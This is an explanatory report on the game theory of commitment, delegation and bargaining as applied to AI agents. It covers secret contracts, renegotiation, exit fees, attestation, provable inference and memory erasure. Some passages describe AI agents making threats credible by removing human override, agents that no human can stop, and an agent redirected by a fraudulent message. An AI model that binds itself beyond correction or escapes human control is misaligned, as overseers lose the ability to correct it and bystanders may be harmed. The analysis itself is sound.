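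Koçkesen and Ok proved a general version for finite two-player games in which the players see every earlier move and backward induction gives a single outcome. One player can hire a delegate, the other can see the hiring but not the contract, and nobody can revise the contract later. If hiring is cheap enough and the other player behaves rationally at every point, the delegating player's possible payoffs, before hiring costs, are its Nash equilibrium payoffs in the original game that are no lower than its backward-induction payoff.

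This condition affects threats and promises very differently. In the earlier example, B demands 5 of A's 10 and threatens to destroy all 10. It is a Nash equilibrium for A to pay and for B to be ready to destroy the 10 if A refuses, since B never has to carry out the threat. B can therefore extort the 5 by letting A see that it has handed over to an agent, even though the agent's instructions are secret. In the investment example, A does not invest in any Nash equilibrium, because if A did, B would gain by secretly telling its agent to keep all 30. An AI agent that hands over to a successor whose code nobody can read may thus be able to threaten others but not reassure them.

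By the same theorem, delegation can also reverse the advantage of moving first. In Stackelberg's market, where the price is 12 minus total output, the leader earned 18 and the follower 9. Suppose the follower's agent has orders to produce enough to drive the price to zero if the leader produces more than 2. A leader that believes this will produce 2 and the agent will produce 5, so the leader will earn 10 and the follower 25. Koçkesen and Ok concluded that the follower has reason to delegate in such markets and the leader does not.

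All this depends on what the other side assumes about a contract it has not seen. The bargaining game also has an equilibrium in which the responder hires nobody, because a proposer that met an agent would think it might well be weak and offer $1. Koçkesen and Ok consider that belief unreasonable, since a responder would be unlikely to pay for an agent just to accept $1. But the belief can also be defended, because a secret tough contract never does better than a secret weak one and does worse if the proposer offers $1.

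The argument for scepticism weakens if the contract may leak. If an agent costs $1, a tough contract earns the responder $4 when the proposer sees it, and loses the responder $1 when the proposer does not see it and offers $1. Once the chance of a leak exceeds 40 per cent, the responder earns more on average than the $1 it would get without an agent, so it does better to hire a tough one whatever the proposer assumes about contracts it hasn't seen.

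An experiment on the same kind of bargaining supports the sceptics. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that responders who used a delegate under an arrangement the proposer did not observe received a smaller share, because proposers expected delegates to be more willing to accept tough offers. Koçkesen and Ok replied that the experiment used different contracts from theirs and so did not test their theory directly.

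When both players can sign secret contracts, the theory rules out even fewer outcomes. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen, 2007) shows that the players can reach any Nash outcome of the original game that gives each of them more than its security level.

### When others may misread a commitment

Other parties may see a commitment but occasionally mistake it for something else. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of such a mistake eliminates the advantage of committing first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out the payoffs in Bagwell's example.

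| Leader's payoff first | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, it will copy that choice, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

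Now suppose the follower receives a signal of the leader's choice that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the follower is sure the leader has played S, it will dismiss a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6, so the leader cannot be certain to play S in equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both play C, as if the follower had no signal.

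van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. In one mixed equilibrium of Bagwell's game, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. A signal of C is then as likely to be a real C as an error, so the follower has reason to take it seriously. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S about 49 per cent of the time after a signal of C. That is just enough punishment to leave the leader indifferent between S and C, and the leader averages 4.99.

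*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives formulas for an equilibrium when the signal is wrong with probability ε. The leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, and a follower who sees the signal C plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). If the signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the leader's average payoff is still about 4.88. Turocy calculated that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

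In another mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S only 1 per cent of the time and averages 4.01, so the calculation alone does not show that the leader keeps its advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria, which selects the one close to the leadership outcome. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that with any number of players, and for almost all payoffs, slight noise approximately preserves at least one of the original backward-induction outcomes.

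Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each level of noise. With 1 per cent noise, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise discouraged leaders from playing S at first, but with experience they moved towards the leadership outcome and away from Bagwell's pure equilibrium.

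If checking the leader's action even slightly lowers the follower's payoff, this can undermine commitment as much as noise does. A follower that already knows what the leader will do has no reason to check, and a leader that nobody checks has no reason to keep its word. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, both players then get the payoffs they would get if the follower could not observe the leader at all. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, since checking is then worthwhile. It can also regain its value if the follower can choose how accurate a signal to buy. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium in this setting that fully preserves the leader's advantage. An agent that wants others to rely on its commitments therefore has reason to make them easy to inspect.

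Deadlock also occurs in bargaining when the responder cannot see offers clearly. If the responder accepted every offer, the proposer would offer less. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* proves that the responder must therefore sometimes reject, even when both sides know each other's preferences, and that more noise in what the responder sees makes rejection more likely.

### When the parties can tear up the contract

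A visible commitment may still fail if the parties who made it can cancel it. Suppose that in Koçkesen and Ok's game the proposer ignores the tough agent and offers $1. If the agent refuses, the responder gets nothing from the proposer. The responder can instead offer the agent its fee plus 50 cents if it accepts, which leaves both better off. Economists call it contract renegotiation when the parties to a binding contract later replace it. A proposer that foresees this will offer $1.

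Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) explain in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* that this problem is general. A secret contract can change the outcome only by making the agent act against its owner's interests in a situation that does not normally arise in the game. If that situation does arise, the owner and agent can both gain by rewriting the contract. When renegotiation is free and they have the same information, the contract cannot create a commitment, even if it is public. It can do so if renegotiation is costly enough. In the bargaining game, only $1 is at stake after a low offer, so the threat remains credible if rewriting the contract costs $1 or more.

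Whether a commitment holds depends on who must agree to change it. If B promises to return 15 to A in a contract with B's own agent, B and the agent can cancel the contract after A has invested and split the 15 between them. If A is a party to the contract, B needs A's consent, and A will not give up 15 for nothing. Making the victim a party to the contract does not protect a threat in the same way, because the victim would gladly agree to cancel it. The threatener needs a contract with someone else who will refuse to cancel.

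An agent that has changed its own goals so that it wants revenge has no reason to renegotiate, unless someone who still holds the old goals can change it back.

An agent working under a contract may refuse an offer because its owner doesn't know what the offer was. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, a proposer offers 1 or 2 out of 3. The responder's agent receives the money and must pay its owner 2 if it accepts the offer and 0.5 if it refuses. The owner sees the agent's answer but not the offer.

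| Offer | Agent's payoff if it accepts | Agent's payoff if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1 | −0.5 |
| **2** | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent therefore refuses 1 and accepts 2. If the proposer offers 1, the agent and its owner would both gain if the owner let the agent accept and pay only 1. But an agent that had received 2 would also want to ask to pay only 1, so that it could keep the difference. An owner who suspects this will refuse the request, so the threat to reject 1 remains credible and the proposer offers 2.

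Renegotiation can undo a threat even when the agent's owner doesn't know what the other player did. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's other example, two players want to make the same choice, left or right. The first mover prefers left and the second prefers right, and each gets 2 from matching on its favourite and 1 from matching on the other. The second mover wants an agent that will choose right whatever the first mover does, so it requires the agent to pay it 2 for choosing right and at least 3 for choosing left. If the first mover goes left anyway, the agent loses 2 by choosing right. It can instead offer its owner 2.5 for the freedom to choose, then go left and lose only 1.5. The owner accepts, whatever it thinks the first mover did, because it would otherwise receive 2. The agent in the bargaining example couldn't afford such an offer, since refusing cost it only 0.5.

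Earlier models relied on private information that arrives after the contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe Dewatripont's (1988) model, in which a firm signs a public contract with its union to keep a competitor out of its market. The union can propose a new contract after the competitor has decided whether to enter, but by then the firm has private information about its own payoffs. The original contract can still deter entry. In a 1995 model by Caillaud and colleagues, firms announce contracts publicly and may then revise them in secret. Whether the announcement commits them depends partly on whether their actions are strategic substitutes or complements.

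Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, examined how strong a threat can be when it rests on a contract that can be renegotiated. An incumbent wants to deter a competitor from entering its market, and only the incumbent will learn whether its costs are low or high. Fighting hurts it more if its costs are high. A contract that always made it fight would not survive renegotiation, because a high-cost incumbent could offer the other signatory more than that party would receive from a fight, whether costs were low or high. So at best only a low-cost incumbent will fight. If the competitor gains 2 from entering unopposed and loses 1 in a fight, the threat deters entry only if the competitor thinks low costs are more than twice as likely as high ones.

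Renegotiation can also help parties to cooperate, if everybody sees the result. In the quantity market, each owner would earn 450 if both firms produced 15, but one owner could earn about 703 by making its manager aggressive. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, studied a version of this market in which each manager's pay is just enough to stop them quitting as long as both firms keep output low. If owner 1 makes its manager aggressive, manager 2's expected pay falls too low and manager 2 threatens to quit. This forces both firms to renegotiate, and they end up with the usual aggressive contracts. With the figures above, owner 1 would then earn 288 instead of 703, so it does better by cooperating and earning 450.

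Merzoni found that the owners can sustain any equal division of the market that gives each firm at least what it would earn under the aggressive contracts. This works only if the contracts are public before and after renegotiation, the firms renegotiate at the same time, and neither can change its contract again before production. A secret last-minute change would bring the dilemma back. The owners' cooperation is also collusion against their customers, who pay 70 per unit instead of 52.

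### Commitments with an exit fee

Many agreements are only partly binding. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, proposed contracts for automated negotiators that either party may leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. They call these leveled commitment contracts because the size of the penalty sets the level of commitment. A contract could instead list what each party must do in every possible circumstance, but the list might be enormous, and an agent might lie about events only it could observe.

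In the main example, a buyer needs a task done and a supplier can do one task. Each may later get a better offer elsewhere. The buyer's best outside price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the supplier's from 0 to 110. If they wait for these outside offers, the buyer expects to pay 50 and the supplier expects to receive 55, so no binding price suits both.

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a price of 52.5, and only the buyer may leave the deal. If leaving carries a penalty of 25, the buyer will leave when it finds a price below 27.5. The following figures come from Sandholm and Lesser's formulas for this case.

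| Penalty for leaving | Chance that the buyer leaves | Buyer's expected cost | Supplier's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | – | 50 | 55 |
| **0** | 52.5% | 38.7 | 53.8 |
| **10** | 42.5% | 43.5 | 57.8 |
| **25** | 27.5% | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| **40** | 12.5% | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| **52.5 or more** | 0% | 52.5 | 52.5 |

With no penalty for leaving, the buyer leaves whenever it finds a better price, so the supplier would rather not sign. With a penalty of 40, the buyer has so little freedom to leave that it would rather not sign. Both gain from signing if the penalty is between 2.5 and about 30. The supplier does best at 25. A higher penalty pays it more each time the buyer leaves, but the buyer leaves so much less often that the supplier gains less overall.

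If both can leave, each has reason to wait for the other to leave first and pay the penalty. Suppose that the penalties are 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier, and the supplier must decide first. The supplier will stay unless it has an offer above about 87, even though any offer above 72.5 would cover the price plus its penalty. It holds out for more because there is a 22.5 per cent chance that the buyer will leave, in which case the supplier collects 30 and can still take its outside offer. Despite this waiting, the buyer's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the supplier's expected income rises to about 61.7.

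Sandholm and Lesser proved that, if outside offers have upper and lower limits, adding exit fees never rules out a deal that a binding contract would allow, because the parties can set the fees too high to be worth paying. Exit fees also suit agents with limited computing power. Such an agent can bid on a rough estimate, calculate more carefully if it wins, and pay to leave if the contract turns out to be a mistake.

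An exit fee affects promises and threats differently. In the investment example, suppose B can break its promise to return 15 by paying A 12 instead. B will do so, but A will still invest, because 12 is more than the 10 it puts in. A promise can therefore work even when its maker is sure to break it. For B's threat to destroy A's money, an exit fee either makes the threat useless or has no effect on it. Carrying out the threat would cost B 2. If the fee is less than 2, B would rather pay it than carry out the threat, so A can safely refuse. If the fee is more than 2, B would carry out the threat, just as it would if it had no way out.

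## How an AI agent could bind itself and prove it

An AI agent that wanted to bind itself would need a method that the other party could check. These methods differ in what they bind, who can verify them, how someone could reverse them and what they cost.

### Means of binding

An agent could fine-tune its own weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, or those of a successor. If the training works, it gives the model a general disposition, such as keeping promises, that also applies in situations nobody foresaw. Other parties can check this only by examining the weights or the training, and whoever holds the weights can train the disposition away. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of governing AI models in use and concluded that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. Proving what the training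 did is also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports on a system called VeriLoRA, which produces proofs for a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. Proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between 34 and 69 hours.

Instructions are far easier to change, and so is the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its memory and tools. An agent can show its instructions to anyone, but its operator can replace them in seconds, and the model may not follow them. As Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), text cannot make an agent comply, because the agent may make mistakes, have other interests or come across a malicious web page that redirects it.

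An agent can also hand a negotiation to a subagent with instructions that the other side can audit. If the subagent is a short program that accepts any offer of at least $50 and refuses the rest, the other side can read it and predict what it will do. Leskelä objects in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that if the subagent is another large model, it may be no easier to understand than the agent that sent it. One remedy is to train the subagent for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. But a more general agent will probably have to carry out whatever the subagent agrees to. The agent that sent the subagent may also be able to recall it.

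Code can bind a particular payment instead of a whole policy. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and it moves money according to fixed rules. In the investment example, the investment could pay its 30 into a contract that sends 15 to each party, so B never holds A's share. Anyone can read a public contract, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) notes that not even its creators can recall it after deployment. But they can include a power to change it, so the other party should check for one. The main limitation is that a smart contract needs a reliable digital source for the facts it depends on, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes. It can register that B has paid A, but according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) it cannot determine whether a data service delivered anything of value.

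Code that cannot control an action may still be able to penalise a breach. B could deposit money in a contract that returns it only if B keeps its word. The deposit works like the goals that B gave itself earlier. A deposit of 16 is enough to make B return the 15, and a deposit of 3 is enough to make it carry out its threat to destroy A's 10. In both cases, if all goes to plan, B gets its deposit back and loses only the use of the money in the meantime. The deposit must exceed the largest gain from a breach, which may be hard to foresee. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that penalties are inadequate where rare payoffs are extremely large, and mention a $20 million loss that resulted from such an imbalance.

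A third party can enforce a commitment by controlling what the agent can do. Ciliberto and colleagues propose running the agent inside a program called an Airlock, which holds the money and documents that a contract covers. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract lets the agency's agent spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or more out of 10, and share the passport only with the consulate. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address from a fraudulent message. The Airlock blocks both actions because the agent cannot prove that either is allowed. It doesn't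 need to detect the motive or the fraud. When the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place, the Airlock pays the agency €300. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass first, the family gets the €300 back.

This method binds an agent that nobody can inspect, but the parties have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. They also have to write a contract that captures what they want, since an agent could satisfy a careless one by booking a flight and a hotel on different dates. An Airlock can block forbidden actions but cannot make an agent work, so a promise of effort still depends on payment. Ciliberto and colleagues provide machine-checked proofs of their guarantees but do not establish how well such contracts would work in practice.

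### Who can vouch for an agent

If a commitment depends on the agent's own policy, someone has to be able to tell what that policy is. Leskelä examined several ways to do this, looking for one that would suit many kinds of commitment, work with many AI designs and take fewer resources than the resulting deals were worth. None clearly met all three criteria.

Leskelä doubts that AI agents built like today's neural networks will have the simple architectures, readable by other agents, that early writers on AI safety often imagined. Developers train these networks in complex environments without fully understanding the result. People's shared evolutionary history equipped them to judge one another. Independently trained AI systems may have no such shared history, and could be worse than people at showing that they are honest. Dividing a network into modules might not help much, because an agent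 could use trustworthy modules for a dishonest purpose. Explaining an agent's past decision is also different from predicting its next one in a negotiation. Leskelä suggests that commitment could still become easier over time, because agents that would gain from being trusted have a reason to build more readable successors.

Agents that cannot read one another's intentions could jointly build a central arbitrator, a more capable system that checks whether each agent intends to keep its commitments. It would not need to punish anyone. However, it may have to be far more capable than the agents it checks. Leskelä points out that people still mostly fail to understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents did, and it could cost more than the deals it certified were worth.

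A less demanding alternative is a network of partial trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can deal through B. The Myerson value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among players with limited links, gives B a share for connecting them. If the deal is worth 10 and has to go through B, each of the three gets 3.33, whereas A and C would get 5 each if they could trust each other directly.

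But trust weakens along a chain. A will invest 10 in return for a promise of 15 only if the chance of being paid is at least two in three. If each link is 90 per cent reliable, A would invest through a chain of three links (73 per cent) but not four (66 per cent). Intermediaries may also be dishonest. Sun and colleagues describe how those who process blockchain transactions can see other people's orders first and trade ahead of them, and warn that a mediator who certifies AI agents could take bribes to misreport its findings.

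### Three claims that need separate proof

Suppose B tells A that it uses a particular model, and that this model will return the 15. A needs evidence for each of these claims:

- The policy B has installed would return the money in this situation.
- That policy is the one now running.
- Nobody will replace it before the payment is due.

A needs separate evidence for each of the three claims. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can identify B's weights but doesn't show how the model behaves. Proof that a particular model made yesterday's decision doesn't show which model will make tomorrow's. If A's doubts about the three claims are independent and equally strong, A must be about 87 per cent sure of each before it invests. The promise is worth 10.9 to A if it is 90 per cent sure of each claim, but only 9.2 if it is 85 per cent sure.

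A threat can work on much weaker evidence. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B will destroy A's 10 if A refuses, A does better to pay any demand below 1.

Leskelä nevertheless expects promises to be easier to verify than threats, because verification usually takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat has no reason to help. The exceptions are simple automatic devices, which suit destructive threats but are too crude for complex trades. If the threatener can publish evidence that anyone can check in seconds, it no longer needs the target's help, although the target can still refuse to look.

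### What can be checked on large models

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, could help establish what policy an agent has. Ansari reported in September 2026 that monitoring a model's internal activity was still at the research stage, and that none of the four large providers examined offered it to customers. Three did show customers a model's reasoning, either in full or as a summary, but the evidence does not establish that this text reflects the computation that produces the answer.

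A can also test the model. If the model pays in each of 300 simulated deals, A can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail to pay in fewer than 1 per cent of similar deals. A learns little from this if the real deal differs from the tests in ways that affect the model. If B wants to keep its weights secret, an auditor can choose the test inputs and B can prove how its model performs on them. Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLMPoT does this for a model with 13 billion parameters in about two minutes per test of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

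B can show which model is running with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of what code it has loaded, and outsiders check the signature. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests on NVIDIA's Hopper chips in which using such an environment slowed language models by less than 7 per cent. The technique is therefore practical for large models, but Ansari found that none of the four providers offered it through the interfaces their customers use. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning, which lets each provider recognise its own output but doesn't let outsiders verify which model produced it.

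Attestation is only as secure as the chip that produces it. Researchers have extracted secrets from secure enclaves by measuring timing and patterns of memory use, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. That gap matters more here than it does against a remote hacker, because an operator who wants to fake a commitment may well own the machine.

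A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trust in a chip. The provider first publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to a particular set of model weights. It then expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers and proves that the answer satisfies them. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. In 2023, Sun and colleagues could cite proofs only for models about the size of GPT-2, which has far fewer parameters than current models.

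Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much larger system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described another in the same month and compared the two. The speeds below come from different hardware and settings.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | One pass through the model |
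| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | A whole reply, including random choices |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 111 | By default, one token of a reply |

Only two months earlier, Ansari had classed such proofs for the largest models as needing roughly five to ten more years of research. Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that FlashProve still takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long. But an agent needs to prove only the few decisions that others rely on. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a deal worth thousands of dollars.

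Sable proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, which chooses the same next token as the original only 86 per cent of the time, so B would have to run that version and commit to its behaviour. Sable also does not hide the weights completely. About 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public, while FlashProve keeps the weights secret.

The prompt matters as much as the weights, because an instruction to keep the money could override a trained habit of paying. Commercial services often add instructions that customers never see. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes work in progress on proofs that cover these hidden prompts without disclosing them. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

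None of these techniques shows that B will still be using the same model when payment is due. B can provide that assurance by giving the verified model exclusive control of the money. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a blockchain wallet that accepts a payment request only if attestation shows that the agent is running the approved code, so an operator who replaces the code loses access to the wallet.

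The rules would also have to stop the operator from ignoring a decision it disliked, or rerunning the model until it got one it preferred. The wallet could send A 15 automatically if no valid request arrived by a deadline. Sable makes rerunning pointless by deriving the model's random choices from a number the client supplies. An ordinary smart contract could handle a simple split of 30 more cheaply, so a verified model is worth using only when the decision requires judgement.

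Developers and operators still control most of these steps. An agent that reaches its model through a provider's interface can often edit its own notes or instruct subagents, but it cannot alter the provider's weights. For now, a commitment that binds a large model's weights usually comes from the company that controls them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sustain and extend themselves as a near-term possibility, but says that people still mostly think of agents as programs that users launch and give goals to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) said that agents with the power to make commitments were not yet widespread.

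### Committing to forget

An agent can also bind itself by giving up information. Suppose A offers to sell B a secret formula that is worth 20 to B if it works and nothing if it doesn't. B wants to inspect the formula before paying, but once B has seen it, B has no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, and Schlegel and Sun propose that AI agents could solve it with "conditional recall". B sends an agent into a trusted execution environment, where the agent inspects the formula and either buys it for, say, 15 or has its memory of the formula deleted.

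Schlegel and Sun model this as a pill that erases chosen memories, and the other players can see who has taken it. They argue that forgetting can also speed up bargaining, because an agent that forgets earlier offers cannot build a reputation for toughness by holding out. But forgetting can also help one side and harm the other. A monopolist often has to charge less because customers expect it to cut prices after the most eager customers have bought. If it can credibly forget who has bought, it may be able to keep its prices high.

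Hardware that can run large models this way exists, though Schlegel and Sun analyse the idea mainly as game theory. The commitment also depends on the information going only to the enclave. If a copy existed elsewhere, or the timing of the agent's work leaked the formula, B could use it without paying.

### Commitments that nobody can revoke

The better an agent binds itself, the harder it becomes to correct a mistake. A commitment may rest on a false belief, be triggered by the wrong event, or require a disproportionate response. Hammond and colleagues point out that some threats are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to AI agents. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Leskelä adds that the Soviet Union told outsiders little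 about it, so the system carried the dangers of automatic retaliation without much of the deterrent benefit.

The value of removing human control depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose a state faces a 4 per cent chance of attack each year, and an attack would do it 100 units of harm. Automatic retaliation cuts that chance to 1 per cent, but each false alarm that leads to a strike does the state 200 units of harm. Officers with the power to cancel a strike can stop nine false alarms in ten, but attackers expect them to hesitate, so the chance of attack is 2 per cent.

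| State's expected loss per year | False alarms in 2% of years | False alarms in 0.2% of years |
|---|---|---|
| **No automatic retaliation** | 4 | 4 |
| **Automatic, officers can cancel** | 2.4 | 2.04 |
| **Automatic, nobody can cancel** | 5 | 1.4 |

The state does better to remove the officers only when false alarms are rare, so a state that underestimates how often they happen will remove the officers when it should keep them. The calculation also leaves out everyone else a mistaken strike would kill, so even a state with accurate figures may take risks that are unacceptable to others.

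Officers with the power to cancel may not use it. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. With many agents, one such error could also trigger other agents' commitments and spread before anybody understood what had happened.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that assistants better at making credible commitments will tend to win more for their users, potentially leaving other people worse off, and that this could lead to an arms race. A provider that kept a human override might then lose customers to one that didn't.

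Sources disagree about whether humans can still stop some agents. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes agents in the Spore.fun experiment that hold their own money and run in sealed hardware, with no human able to stop them. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* adds that running out of money need not stop such an agent permanently, because anyone can send it more. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet alone does not free an agent from human control, since operators can still shut down the models or machines it relies on. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes one blockchain agent as unstoppable, but that agent needed a working blockchain, enough funds, a computer to produce proofs and regular signatures from a particular key. Its operator controlled the computer and the key, and could have halted it at any time. Anyone relying on such an agent's commitments,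 or worried about its mistakes, should therefore find out who holds those controls.

Hammond and colleagues recommend deciding which commitments AI systems may make and in which domains, and keeping humans involved when the stakes are high, as governments have begun to do for nuclear weapons. They also suggest giving agents unique identifiers, so that agents can earn trust through their reputations and rely less on commitment devices that can also be used for extortion. Finally, they propose developing agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly when circumstances change.

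One option is to let a human cancel B's commitment only with A's consent, as with a contract that A has signed. A would refuse to cancel B's promises but agree to cancel its threats, so only the promises would hold. People could then correct many mistakes without making promises worthless. However, the rule would also weaken threats that deter attacks, because the attacker would agree to cancel them, and it would not protect outsiders from a deal that benefits both A and B.

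## Bargaining when both sides can commit

In most of the examples so far, only one party could commit. If two AI agents can both bind themselves, each has an incentive to commit to a demand that the other must accommodate, and their demands may be incompatible.

### Dividing a fixed sum

In the demand game, which John Nash published in 1953, two players each demand a share of 100 without knowing what the other will ask for. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium. A player who expects the other to demand 30 does best to demand 70, and a player who expects the other to demand 70 does best to demand 30. The same reasoning supports 50 and 50, or 99 and 1. Both players demanding 100 is also an equilibrium, since neither could then gain by asking for less.

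Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) examines bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. In such bargaining, the party that cannot retreat has the advantage, provided that the other side has not already committed itself. One example is a buyer who has ruled out paying more than $16,000 for a house by betting that he won't.

Schelling then imagined a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes an offer with those words wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But suppose the two sides bargain by letter, and each is bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. The buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller's demand for $19,000 is already in the post. The sale then fails, although both would have gained from a sale at any price in between.

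A party can also benefit when others know they cannot communicate with it, because nobody can deter it from committing by committing first.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) point out in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that Nash and Schelling reached opposite conclusions about uncertainty. Nash added some uncertainty to the demand game and arrived at a single, efficient outcome. Schelling thought that uncertainty about the other side's commitments could leave both sides with nothing. Economists have since built models to find out when each is right.

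### Attempts that may fail

Suppose A and B will split 100 equally if neither has made a commitment. Each may first try to commit to demanding 80, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other. If only one succeeds, it gets 80 and the other accepts 20. If both succeed, they get nothing. A failed attempt carries no penalty.

If only A tries, it can expect 50 + 30*q*, and B can expect 50 − 30*q*. If both try, each can expect

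80*q*(1 − *q*) + 20*q*(1 − *q*) + 50(1 − *q*)² = 50(1 − *q*²).

| A's expected payoff | *q* = 0.5, B tries | *q* = 0.5, B does not | *q* = 0.9, B tries | *q* = 0.9, B does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A tries** | 37.5 | 65 | 9.5 | 77 |
| **A does not** | 35 | 50 | 23 | 50 |

When attempts to commit succeed half the time, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by trying, whether or not the other does, so both try and average 37.5 each instead of the 50 they would get if neither tried. When attempts succeed nine times in ten, A should try only if it expects B not to, which makes the game Chicken. The game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken when the probability of success, *q*, reaches 0.6.

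More reliable commitments help in this example only if the players can settle who will give way. If they can't, and each tries to commit with probability two-thirds at *q* = 0.9, they deadlock 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent under the less reliable method, and average 32 each.

Each player would also do better by trying to commit to all 100 instead of 80, because an uncommitted opponent gives way to either demand. If both can try for 100, the game is no longer Chicken unless success is certain. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets nothing whether or not it tried, and if B's attempt fails, A gains by having tried. So both try, and at *q* = 0.9 each still averages only 9.5.

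In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, as Chlaß and Miettinen summarise it, each player can try to commit or wait, and an attempt to commit may fail. In the only equilibrium, both players try to commit to claiming everything. If attempts were certain to succeed and had even a small cost, a player who was sure the other would try would do better to wait. Some risk of failure can therefore make a clash harder to avoid.

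Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, objected to how this model treats failed attempts to commit. A player whose attempt fails has to back down, whatever the other does. But a player who was free to choose would hold out if they saw the other about to back down. The model therefore assumes an equal split after two failures, which the players would not necessarily choose.

### Demands that are costly to withdraw

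In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, two bargainers make their demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each privately learns its penalty for backing down and then chooses whether to do so. In Dutta's version, the penalty is either zero or, with probability *q*, greater than everything at stake.

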